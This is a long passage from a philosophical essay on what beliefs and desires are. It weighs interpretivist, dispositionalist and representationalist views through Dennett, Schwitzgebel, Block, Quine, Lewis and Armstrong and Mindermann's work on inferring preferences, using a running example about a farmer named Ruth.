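Dennett thinks we can doubt the claim about brains without doubting the claim about behaviour, which he considers "confirmed beyond skepticism". The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, for instance, would have explained a man's wanting ice cream by the rewards he got from eating it in the past. If Skinner were right, people would still buy ice cream just as predictably, even if nothing in their heads resembled the sentence "I want some ice cream".

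In 1981 Dennett nevertheless thought that some loose version of the claim about brains would prove correct. His reason was *combinatorial explosion*. Making a machine recognise ten per cent more words may require it to be many times more complex internally, and the design soon becomes too large for any computer. The brain is finite and fast, yet it keeps learning new words and ways of behaving. It must therefore use compact principles that generate new representations from old ones, and human language was the only known model of such a system. Dennett summed up the argument as "what else could it be?", but warned that every detailed model of an inner language had run into the same explosion.

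### Beliefs as separate causes

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon considered networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. They argued that if human memory works like some of these networks, there are no beliefs.

Their argument depends on the claim that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content, which can individually cause behaviour. They call this *propositional modularity*. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, knows she can do both at her office, and goes there. People ordinarily think she may have gone only to see the assistant, even though she also wanted to send e-mail.

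Ramsey and his colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit to sort 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", into true and false. No single part of the trained network stored the information that dogs have fur. Each connection contributed to the answers for many statements, so it made no sense to ask whether that piece of information, and not another, had caused a particular answer. When they trained a second network with one extra statement, "fish have eggs", its connections differed throughout. Both networks classified "dogs have fur" as true, but they had no recognisable inner state in common that accounted for it.

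One reply is that folk psychology makes no claim about inner parts. Hornsby thinks that what people know about one another's reasons doesn't have to reappear in the design of the brain, so networks can't threaten that knowledge. This reply is too quick, because people do think there's a difference between going in order to see the assistant and going in order to send e-mail.

Interpretivists can find this difference in what Alice would have done. If she would have stayed at home on hearing that the assistant was ill, but not on hearing that the e-mail was down, then she went in order to see the assistant. This doesn't require a separate inner state for each reason. But if she would have gone for either reason alone, and nothing else she says or does favours one of them, interpretivists have to accept that there's no fact about which reason moved her. Ramsey and his colleagues are right that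 this departs from what most people assume, though it is much less drastic than concluding that Alice had no reasons at all.

Such a small network also can't show what larger ones contain, and researchers now look for separate belief-like states inside language models.

### The same belief in different machinery

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that we should distinguish the beliefs people attribute to one another from any inner states that psychologists call beliefs. Two surfaces can reflect light differently and look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different viewers. Similarly, Curry thinks that people in different inner states can share a belief, and that one inner state can count as different beliefs for different observers.

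Delia, preoccupied with work, orders a coffee and warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is hot. Mo, the barista, pours it. All three believe there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo's mind represents a Guatemalan French roast at 196°F in stoneware made by a local potter, while Roger thinks any drinking vessel is a mug and doesn't know that there are different kinds of coffee. The three will draw different conclusions and act differently. Curry sees no good reason to pick any one of their inner states as the real belief that there is hot coffee in the mug.

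Fodor could answer that all three have the same inner sentence and differ only in what else they think. Nobody has ruled this out, but the attribution is plainly true before anyone has checked for a shared inner sentence. This suggests that we aren't claiming there is one when we attribute the belief to them.

Curry adapts a case of Dennett's to argue the converse, that beliefs can differ while inner states stay the same. Brown and Jones are interpreting Ella, a troubled woman who feels no joy and says she wants to die. Brown takes people at their word and thinks she believes she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, so he thinks Ella is confused about what she believes. Both know the same facts about how Ella is disposed to act, think and feel, and they predict her behaviour equally well. Curry concludes that Ella believes one thing for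 Brown and another for Jones.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which Curry also relies on, supports this better than the Jones example, which critics can easily resist by saying that Jones has a bad theory. If a distant planet had an exact copy of Ruth living on an exact copy of her farm, the two women's brains would match, but each would want her own farm kept and would never have heard of the other's. So what someone wants depends partly on where they are and what they have dealt with, which even a perfect map of the brain would leave out.

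### If neurons do all the work

Curry accepts that inner states, not attributed beliefs, directly produce behaviour. This seems to confirm an old objection to Dennett's view. Events in Ruth's nerves and muscles fully cause every movement of her hand. If her wish is a pattern and not one of those events, it seems to have nothing left to cause.

Davidson faces a similar objection, even though he thinks mental events are physical. If the strict laws cover only an event's physical features, its mental features may make no difference to what it causes. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes a comparison from Fred Dretske: a brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that isn't why it broke the window. Fodor called the fear that meaning is always causally irrelevant in this way "epiphobia".

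Dennett answered this fear with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign, whose meaning matters more to the crowd than its lettering. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, he complains that readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He blames a narrow idea of causation drawn from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon makes the same idea more precise. The pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet is enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so redness better explains why it pecks. Similarly, Ruth would still have contacted the lawyer if her neurons had fired in a slightly different order, but not if she hadn't wanted to keep the farm.

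One objection is that something can make a difference to what happens without directly causing it. Dennett partly agrees. Lalor quotes him as writing in 1990 that "meanings cannot directly cause things to happen", although evolution and learning can make them correspond to brain structures that do. Dretske proposes that meaning explains how the brain came to be wired as it is. A state that indicates danger triggers flight now because it indicated danger in the past.

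Lalor thinks both of them concede too much. He imagines a man who wants charcoal briquets but doesn't know what they are made of, so he finds a dealer in the telephone book and comes home with some. In a town where "briquets" meant something else, he would have made the same movements and come home with something else. The man's nerves explain why his arm moved, but to explain why he came home with briquets we also need the dealer, the telephone book and the way his neighbours use the word. Similarly, Ruth's nerves can explain why her finger moved, but not why she rang the lawyer rather than someone else.

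One difficulty arises only for the view that wishes are patterns. If Ruth's wish is just a pattern in her behaviour, it can't have caused her telephone call, because the call is part of the pattern and nothing causes its own parts. The interpretivist should answer that the wish consists in how Ruth was already disposed to behave before she picked up the telephone. Saying that she rang because she wanted to keep the farm is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. The explanation is true and useful, but something in the structure of the glass, or in Ruth's brain, must also have been a cause. On this account, wishes explain actions but need not be separate inner causes of the kind Fodor describes.

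### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block described the best-known counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In it, programmers list every sensible conversation, up to an hour long, that anyone could have by typing, and store the list in a machine. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

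Nobody could build this machine, because it would need to store too many replies. Suppose the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. By the 27th turn, there are 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, possible sequences of remarks, and the machine needs a reply for each. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The list of replies is uncompressed, like the bit map of a picture.

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that his test of belief looks shallow but "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that passes it. Because of combinatorial explosion, nothing in our universe could pass by storing every reply in advance, so anything that passes must generate its replies some other way. But Block's objection requires only that such a storage machine be possible in principle, because Dennett is trying to define what believing consists in. If we trust behaviour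 because it is good evidence of how a thing works inside, we have conceded that its inner workings matter.

Dennett could instead accept that the machine has beliefs. He would then concede nothing about inner structure, but the conclusion is hard to believe. If the judge types that his mother has died, the machine prints condolences that a programmer wrote before the conversation began. It seems more natural to attribute the sympathy to the programmer, just as we would attribute the sympathy in an old letter to its writer. If so, the source of a pattern helps determine whose beliefs it reveals, and Dennett's definition doesn't include sources.

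The most plausible repair is to add a condition on internal processes, requiring a believer to work out what to do rather than look it up in a list of ready-made responses. This gives up Dennett's claim that predictable behaviour is *all* there is to being a believer. But the condition is much weaker than Fodor's, because a system could meet it without inner sentences or a separate state for each belief.

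### A body run from Mars

In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and present stimulation, so the Body, as he calls it, behaves exactly as a person would in all circumstances. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires, and is "just a Martian marionette".

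In *Interpretivism*, Byrne considers what this means for the view that somebody believes something if and only if a suitably informed *Ideal Interpreter* would attribute that belief to them. The Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human being who makes no mistakes in applying our ordinary methods of interpretation. Byrne thinks that Peacocke's verdict is debatable, but that interpretivists could accept it by letting the interpreter know what is inside the head, so that she could refuse to attribute beliefs to a hollow body. They would keep the link between belief and interpretation, but concede that something can behave entirely convincingly and still lack beliefs because of the machinery inside it.

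Interpretivism would be worse off if the Martians' intentions were what disqualified The Body. The interpreter would then have to find out whether the Martians were thinkers before she could decide whether The Body was one. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, so she might never reach an answer.

Byrne argues that the Martians and the distance don't matter. Shrinking the computer and putting it inside The Body's skull shouldn't change our opinion of The Body's mental life. Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978) supports this with the reverse case. Surgeons move his brain to a vat, from which it controls his body by radio, and he goes on thinking much as before.

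Without the distance, only the list remains in Peacocke's example, and The Body is the same as Block's machine except that it has arms and legs. The same modest condition would exclude both, but it wouldn't exclude Ruth, even if neuroscientists found nothing in her brain that matched her wish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, far too few to store a ready-made reply for every conversation she might have, so it must produce her replies in some other way.

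## Beliefs as dispositions, and people who half believe

If Ruth's wish consists in how she is disposed to behave, it isn't obvious why a definition of wishing should mention interpretation. *Dispositionalism* leaves interpretation out. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the classic statement of the view that beliefs are dispositions. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and agree when others say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. Most readers took Ryle to be reducing talk about the mind to talk about behaviour, and that project soon met objections. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that a man who believes his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes will go to the station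 only if he wants to meet her. We can't say what the belief disposes him to do without mentioning his desires, and we can't define his desires by behaviour without mentioning his beliefs.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives up the reduction but keeps the shudder. He sorts the dispositions that make up a belief into three main kinds. For Ruth's belief that the barn roof leaks, they might include:

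- **Behavioural:** she'll put a bucket under the hole, and tell a roofer about it if he asks.
- **Phenomenal**, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences: she'll feel uneasy when it starts to rain, and surprised if the floor is dry after a storm.
- **Cognitive:** she'll conclude that hay stored in the barn will get wet.

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions associated with a belief its *stereotype*. Nobody could list them all, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone with all of them has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but in between, whether she has the belief depends on how many of the dispositions she has, how central they are and why we want to know.

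The dispositions also hold only when other things are equal. Suppose Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but doesn't want to share it, so he tells a thirsty guest that there isn't any. The lie doesn't count against his believing there is beer, because he lies about it only in special circumstances and will go to the fridge himself once the guest has left.

Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs are like personality traits. To be an extravert is to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in groups and so on. Something in an extravert's brain produces these tendencies, but a person with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. Some attitudes are hard to classify as either beliefs or personality traits. For example, a man can believe he is God's gift to women without believing in God or ever having said the sentence to himself. He expects women to welcome his advances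 and quickly forgets when they don't.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a broader view, *superficialism*, which holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on facts about neurons or the mind's underlying design. He counts Dennett and Davidson as superficialists, but he includes conscious experience among the surface facts. He also suggests escaping Chisholm's circle by defining all the mental states together, in terms of the behaviour and experiences that the whole network leads to.

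This gives Schwitzgebel a different answer to Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list. He can't object to the list, because it is part of the machine's design. But if the machine feels nothing, it lacks a large part of the stereotype and is at best a borderline believer. He uses the word "belief*" for the state of a system that matches only the rest of the stereotype.

### With or without an interpreter

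Dennett and Schwitzgebel would usually agree about what Ruth believes, but they define believing differently. Dennett defines it in terms of the interpretation that best predicts what she does. For a pure dispositionalist, she believes something if she has the right dispositions, and an interpreter only discovers what she already believes. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, states a strong version of the opposite view, that an interpreter makes somebody a believer.

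Dennett and Schwitzgebel also disagree about whether inner experience matters to belief. Suppose someone always behaves as if plaid dungarees were hideous, but whenever he sees a pair, he feels delighted, or his only inner experience is the sound of a trumpet. Dennett's definition counts him as believing that they are hideous, because attributing that belief to him predicts what he does. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would hesitate to attribute it, since we want to know what people feel as well as what they will do.

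### The professor and the smoker

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor with liberal politics. In a version from 2010, she sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent but reacts to people as if they were not. The version in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) is about beauty. Juliet deplores racist standards of beauty, and she praises the looks of her black acquaintances' children more readily than those of white children. Yet at the beach her quickest judgements favour the white bathers. She has to make an effort to admire photographs of old black men and to hold back her admiration for the white models in advertisements. In her most reflective moments, she suspects all this about herself.

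A representationalist could say either of two things about whether Juliet believes that the races are equal. She may have only one relevant inner sentence, "White people are superior," in which case her sincere report of her own belief is false. Or she may also have the sentence "The races are equal." The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum prefer the second answer. They think that people store beliefs in separate fragments that needn't agree, and that someone like Juliet draws on an egalitarian fragment when she speaks and plans, and on a racist one when she reacts without thinking. On either answer, there is a definite fact about which sentences she has stored, even if nobody knows it.

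Schwitzgebel's answer is that Juliet "kind of" believes the races are equal. He thinks that once we have described how she is disposed to act, think and feel in different situations, there is nothing left to discover about what she really believes. Her state differs from being 60 per cent confident, because she is quite sure the races are equal when she discusses the question and at other times reacts the other way without hesitation. How we should describe her depends on our purpose. We can say that she believes in equality if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we shouldn't if we are choosing someone to interview applicants.

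The intentional stance doesn't clearly settle what Juliet believes. If we attribute to her the belief that the races are equal, we predict her speeches correctly but not her snap judgements, and attributing the opposite belief reverses this. Attributing both doesn't help, because contradictory beliefs don't make any particular response rational. This is one of the cases in which Dennett accepts that nothing settles what somebody believes, but there is still a fact about why nothing does. Juliet follows one pattern when she reflects and another when she doesn't, and anyone who knows this can predict her better than someone who insists that she either has the belief or lacks it.

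Desires can be mixed in the same way. Suppose Ruth's son Tom smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop. He also wants a cigarette, but that doesn't make this an in-between case. The two desires have different contents, and he could fully have both, just as Ruth might want both to keep the farm and to have the money. It is harder to say whether he wants to stop at all. He has thrown away several packets, and he feels ashamed when his daughter complains about the smell. But he has missed two appointments at a clinic, and he was relieved when it cancelled the third.

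A representationalist might say that Tom has one sentence about stopping and another about smoking in his desire box, and that the one about smoking usually determines what he does. Or they might say that Tom has only the sentence about smoking and is mistaken about what he wants.

A dispositionalist asks how well Tom fits the stereotype of someone who wants to stop, and whether his craving excuses his failures as Joe's meanness excused his lie. One test is whether Tom would take a harmless pill that removed the craving for good. If he would take it at once, he fails only when the craving gets in the way, and we can say he wants to stop. If he would put the pill in a drawer and keep meaning to take it, he only half wants to stop.

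Schwitzgebel complains that people who identify their attitudes with what they sincerely say can excuse themselves too easily, because they can always console themselves that the spirit was willing but the flesh was weak. He answers that "the flesh is the spirit, in large part", meaning that people's attitudes consist largely in how they act and react.

Whether Tom would take the pill also matters from the intentional stance. If he would, the single interpretation that he wants to stop but often gives in to a craving predicts both what he says and what he does. If he would leave it in the drawer, interpreting him as wanting to stop predicts his promises, interpreting him as wanting to go on predicts most of what he does about them, and neither interpretation is clearly better. His daughter can still predict that he'll agree to see a doctor and won't make the appointment.

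### Do dispositions explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a theory of belief should explain dispositions. People asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards do it quickly and make few mistakes. They are slower and make more mistakes if asked for the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, even though the correct pile is the same. A representationalist can explain this by saying that their belief about the task now contains two negations, which they have to work through as they sort. A dispositionalist can say that they are disposed to sort slowly, but this doesn't explain why.

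They make a similar complaint about how beliefs change. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The standard explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, whereas those who lied for $1 felt uncomfortable until they persuaded themselves that the task had been fun.

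Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply this idea to one of Schwitzgebel's examples. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She also deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. Schwitzgebel treats this criticism as one more disposition in a mixed set. But if Geraldine has two conflicting beliefs about her son, the discomfort of holding both could explain why she is so hard on her friend.

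Schwitzgebel replies that he doesn't object to studying the mind's underlying design. But such study would give us a science of human beings, or of mammals, whereas an account of belief should also cover aliens who are built differently. Even if psychologists found what produces extraversion in the human brain, extraversion would still be a matter of how people tend to act and feel, and nobody calls personality psychology unscientific for treating it that way.

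In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also argues that representationalists are committed to facts that probably don't exist. He calls one difficulty the *Problem of Causal Specification*. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles, and so on. If these beliefs vary in nine details with ten options each, there are a billion of them. On the strictest version of representationalism, there must be an exact fact about which of them caused her to get up.

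Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could settle which beliefs people store. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to work out. Such a result would be good evidence about a few beliefs, but it wouldn't make it much more plausible that exactly one of Cynthia's billion beliefs, or exactly 37, was responsible.

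Schwitzgebel compares the choice between the two theories to the choice between defining an illness by its symptoms and defining it by its cause. A fever is a high temperature, whatever produced it, while malaria is an infection with a particular parasite. Doctors can explain a fever even though the definition of a fever doesn't include a cause. So the objection defeats dispositionalism only if belief is more like malaria. Schwitzgebel thinks we should decide by asking why we care about what people believe and want. Ruth's children care about what she would do and how she would feel if they sold the farm, which suggests that a wish is more like a fever.

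He was less firm in a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, where he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe their daughter is at school. His later argument about aliens suggests that he wouldn't need to abandon it.

### Which dispositions belong together?

Ruth wants to keep the farm. She is disposed to hide the deeds from a buyer, to feel sick at the sight of a "for sale" sign and to hum while she peels potatoes. According to Schwitzgebel, the first two dispositions, but not the humming, have to do with her wish because people would regard only those two as typical of someone with that wish.

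Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that this account still depends on interpreters. A stereotype is a model that people use to interpret one another. If having a belief is just matching such a model, there can be no beliefs without interpreters. Dispositionalists could say that the dispositions belong together because one inner state produces them all. But then the belief might as well be that state, and they would no longer be superficialists. Curry compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Likewise, Ruth would have the same dispositions in a world without interpreters, but Curry thinks they wouldn't amount to beliefs.

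Curry was replying to the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who doubts that beliefs are fully real but thinks dispositionalism works better without interpretivism. Posłajko objects that interpretivists haven't explained how interpretation could help to *make* a belief, and repeats the objection against another interpretivist, Bruno Mölder, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. Boulders exist whether or not anyone interprets them. If interpretivists mean only that beliefs are harder to recognise than boulders, dispositionalists can agree. If they mean that beliefs exist in a different way, Posłajko thinks they still have to explain the difference.

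Brice Bantegnie has suggested that regular laws might tie the dispositions in a belief together, which would group them without needing an interpreter or a single inner state. Posłajko finds this attractive but sees little evidence for it. He thinks the dispositions we group under one belief are rather haphazard, since someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or may plunge in to show off.

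This seems too pessimistic. What people do about a cold sea depends on what else they want, but Anne usually knows much of that. If she learns that Ruth has hidden the deeds, she can predict how Ruth will react to a sign, but she learns nothing about the humming. By Dennett's standard, the first two dispositions belong to a real pattern, and would even if nobody had noticed.

Curry accepts that such patterns are real. He argues that there are countless others, nearly all uninteresting, and that only our ways of interpreting people single out some of them as beliefs. He is right, but it doesn't follow that beliefs depend on interpreters for their existence. Geologists call a rock a boulder if it is more than 256 millimetres across, but there were boulders before they chose that figure. Similarly, if everyone stopped interpreting one another tomorrow, Ruth would still be disposed to hide the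 deeds, and it seems natural to say that she would still want to keep the farm. Curry can reply that we are applying our own model of wanting when we say this. We are, just as we apply our own definition of a boulder when we say that boulders existed before geologists.

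## Rival interpretations of the same person

Two people who know Ruth equally well may disagree about what she wants. Anne thinks her mother wants the farm kept. Anne's brother thinks Ruth mainly wants her children to stay on good terms, and keeps the farm because she is sure they would quarrel over the money from a sale. Both expect Ruth to turn down the buyer. If people have whatever desires the best interpretation attributes to them, it matters whether two interpretations can be equally good. *Indeterminacy of interpretation* is the possibility that two sets of beliefs and desires fit a person equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

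### Quine's translation manuals

The idea comes from Quine's work on translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A linguist meets a man whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" He says yes to every rabbit and no to an owl. But the tests equally support a second linguist's translation, "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

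They could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only if they already know the man's expression for "is the same as". If the expression they use really means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes on either translation.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Even if the linguists agreed on a complete physical theory of the world, including everything the man is disposed to say, they could still write different translation manuals, and no further fact could make one of them right. Quine still thought translation was possible. The linguist has good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", since conversation will go more smoothly if she assumes that the man sees the world much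 as she does.

The argument assumes that only observable behaviour can determine what words mean. Fodor would say that the man's inner sentences determine what his words mean. Davidson and Dennett agree with Quine and extend his conclusion from words to beliefs and desires, but they disagree about how much it matters.

### Fahrenheit, Celsius and Ella

Davidson thought it mattered very little that two good interpretations of Ruth could differ. He thought they would record the same facts about her in different ways, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius record the same air temperature. A formula converts either number into the other, and nobody infers from the two scales that temperature is unreal.

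Dennett calls the analogy with temperature scales flawed, because two interpretations can make different predictions and two temperature scales never do. In his example, which Curry later adapted, Brown and Jones broadly agree about Ella's beliefs and desires but simplify them differently, so they sometimes place different bets on what she will do.

Suppose Brown and Jones bet a thousand times on what Ella will do. They agree on 900 bets and are right on 850 of them, and they dismiss their 50 shared mistakes as noise. They disagree on the other 100, and each wins 50. Neither can find any pattern in these wins and losses that would help him improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does.

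Dennett denies that Ella's death has to show that Brown understood her better. Jones has as much right to treat it as noise as Brown had when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. An interpreter can still be refuted, for example if he can save his view only by inventing ever stranger stories about what she thought she was doing. Dennett also grants that the evidence would come to favour Brown in the last moments before Ella acted. But he thinks the details that could have warned Jones earlier would be visible only from the design or physical stance.

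He is right that one event needn't outweigh a long record, but he treats the bets as equally informative. A taste for lobster affects little besides what someone eats, whereas a settled wish to die would normally affect their plans, friendships and work. Two interpretations that disagreed about that wish should have made different predictions many times before the end. A tie between interpretations is therefore harder to believe when they disagree about a central desire than when they disagree about a minor one.

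If Ella's death was no accident, Brown was right about what she intended at the end. But it doesn't show that she had wanted to die all year. People can act in one terrible hour against what they have wanted for a long time, so Jones may have been right about the previous year.

Dennett says that when two patterns tie, the choice between them is up to the observer. But a third interpreter could do better than Brown or Jones by giving even odds whenever they disagree. Suppose that in those cases each man gives his own prediction a 90 per cent probability and is right half the time. On the score used for Centaur, where lower is better, each averages 1.20 and the third interpreter averages 0.69. This supports Dennett's view that nothing settles the disputed questions, but it suggests that an observer should leave them open instead of picking a side. Byrne's Ideal Interpreter would do the same,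 concluding that it is indeterminate whether such a person has the belief.

### Three explanations of one refusal

In a footnote, Dennett describes a stranger kind of tie, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because each thinks it is running a different program. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

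People's desires raise the same problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study inverse reinforcement learning, a way of using software to infer what people want from what they do. They explain a person's behaviour with a *reward function*, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*. The reward function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function fit the person when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

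Suppose we see Ruth make a single choice, which is to refuse the buyer's offer. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for selling | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Refuse |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Refuse |
| Indifferent: refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

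If Ruth is a rational planner, she wants the farm kept. If she is an anti-rational planner, who always does the opposite of what would serve her, she wants to be rid of it. If she is an indifferent planner, whose actions don't depend on her desires, she needn't want anything.

Watching Ruth for longer won't help. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so if a planner and reward function together fit everything she will ever do, the same pair with both signs reversed fits it too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing. They also prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

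### Why simplicity doesn't help

The natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Millhouse's measure of simplicity already counted against the idea that Ruth wants to sell but has a separate excuse for refusing each buyer. It does not count against the anti-rational planner in the same way, because a single rule covers every refusal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Reversing both signs barely lengthens the program, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

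The indifferent planner is at least as hard to exclude. Running any fitting planner on its reward function produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines can turn a program for π into a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. That planner and a simple reward function therefore always form a pair close to the simplest possible. The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour may well contain a line about keeping the farm. Simplicity is a reason to include that line, but not to classify it as something she wants rather than as part of how she behaves.

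The rational planner has a similar problem when we consider more than one choice. A few extra lines can also produce a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else. This interpretation makes her perfectly rational, but it also implies that she wanted to scrape the gatepost with her tractor.

A sensible interpretation has to count the scrape as a mistake. This probably makes it longer, because it has to specify which mistakes a person makes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an accurate planner would have to get the size of both effects right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible interpretation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable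 programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair had a one-character name. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, we could exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming that Ruth usually serves her own wants better than chance would, and the indifferent one by assuming that she would act differently if she wanted something else. We would still need to know which of her actions are mistakes. Many human errors are systematic, but researchers often assume that people tend to choose the better option and err at random. On that assumption, a mistake that someone makes repeatedly looks like a preference.

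People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions, though they don't share all of them. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour and found systematic differences.

### What charity can exclude

Dennett and Davidson both start from the normative assumption that the people they interpret are largely rational. Interpretivists hold that something counts as a desire partly because the person tends to bring about what would satisfy it. If Ruth's wishes were instead hidden items, the assumption would be a guess without evidence. On the interpretivist view, if Ruth reliably works to prevent a sale, a number that is high for selling measures what she wants to avoid, and "she wants to sell and always acts against it" is a misleading way of writing "she wants to keep the farm". Davidson's comparison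 with temperature fits this case well, because reversing both signs converts one description into the other.

This reply deals with complete reversals, but ordinary doubts about people are rarely so extreme. Ruth's son Tom may want to go on smoking and be fairly good at getting what he wants, or he may want to stop and be weak when a craving comes. Both interpretations make him roughly rational, so we can't use the demand for rationality to decide between them. Whether he would take the pill that would remove his craving is a better test.

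### Lewis's constraints

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), tries to list everything that an interpretation must satisfy, and proposes six principles. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind or language.

| Principle | What it requires | Does it constrain desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing | Yes |
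| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for how he behaves | Yes |
| Truthfulness | He wants to avoid saying what is false, and expects the same of others | Yes, those about speech |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | No |
| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes | Not as Lewis states it |
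| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours | Yes |

Rationalization excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. Charity counts against a wish to scrape gateposts, because we would have no such wish in Ruth's place. But Charity also depends on who is interpreting her, since a daughter who loves the farm and a son who wants the money may each find it natural to attribute their own wishes to her. Lewis suspected that there should be a version of Manifestation for desires but didn't see how to state it. Such a principle would be useful in Ruth's case, since much of the evidence for her wish is that she has told people about it.

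These principles are normative assumptions too. Lewis wouldn't mind, because he thought they belong to the common-sense theory that defines the words "belief" and "desire". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. Knowing about other people should help us tell Ruth's slips from her wishes, but it won't exclude the reversed interpretation, because we could apply that to everybody at once.

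Lewis accepts some indeterminacy, since perhaps no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and several compromises are equally good. He gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example, and Tom might be another. But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what somebody believes or desires. If anyone proves that this can happen, he says, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

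### Trading beliefs against desires

Rationalization alone leaves room for rival interpretations, because different desires combined with different beliefs can make the same action rational. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She can fold or call, which means staying in and comparing cards, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may hope to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Calling is rational in both cases, even though she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

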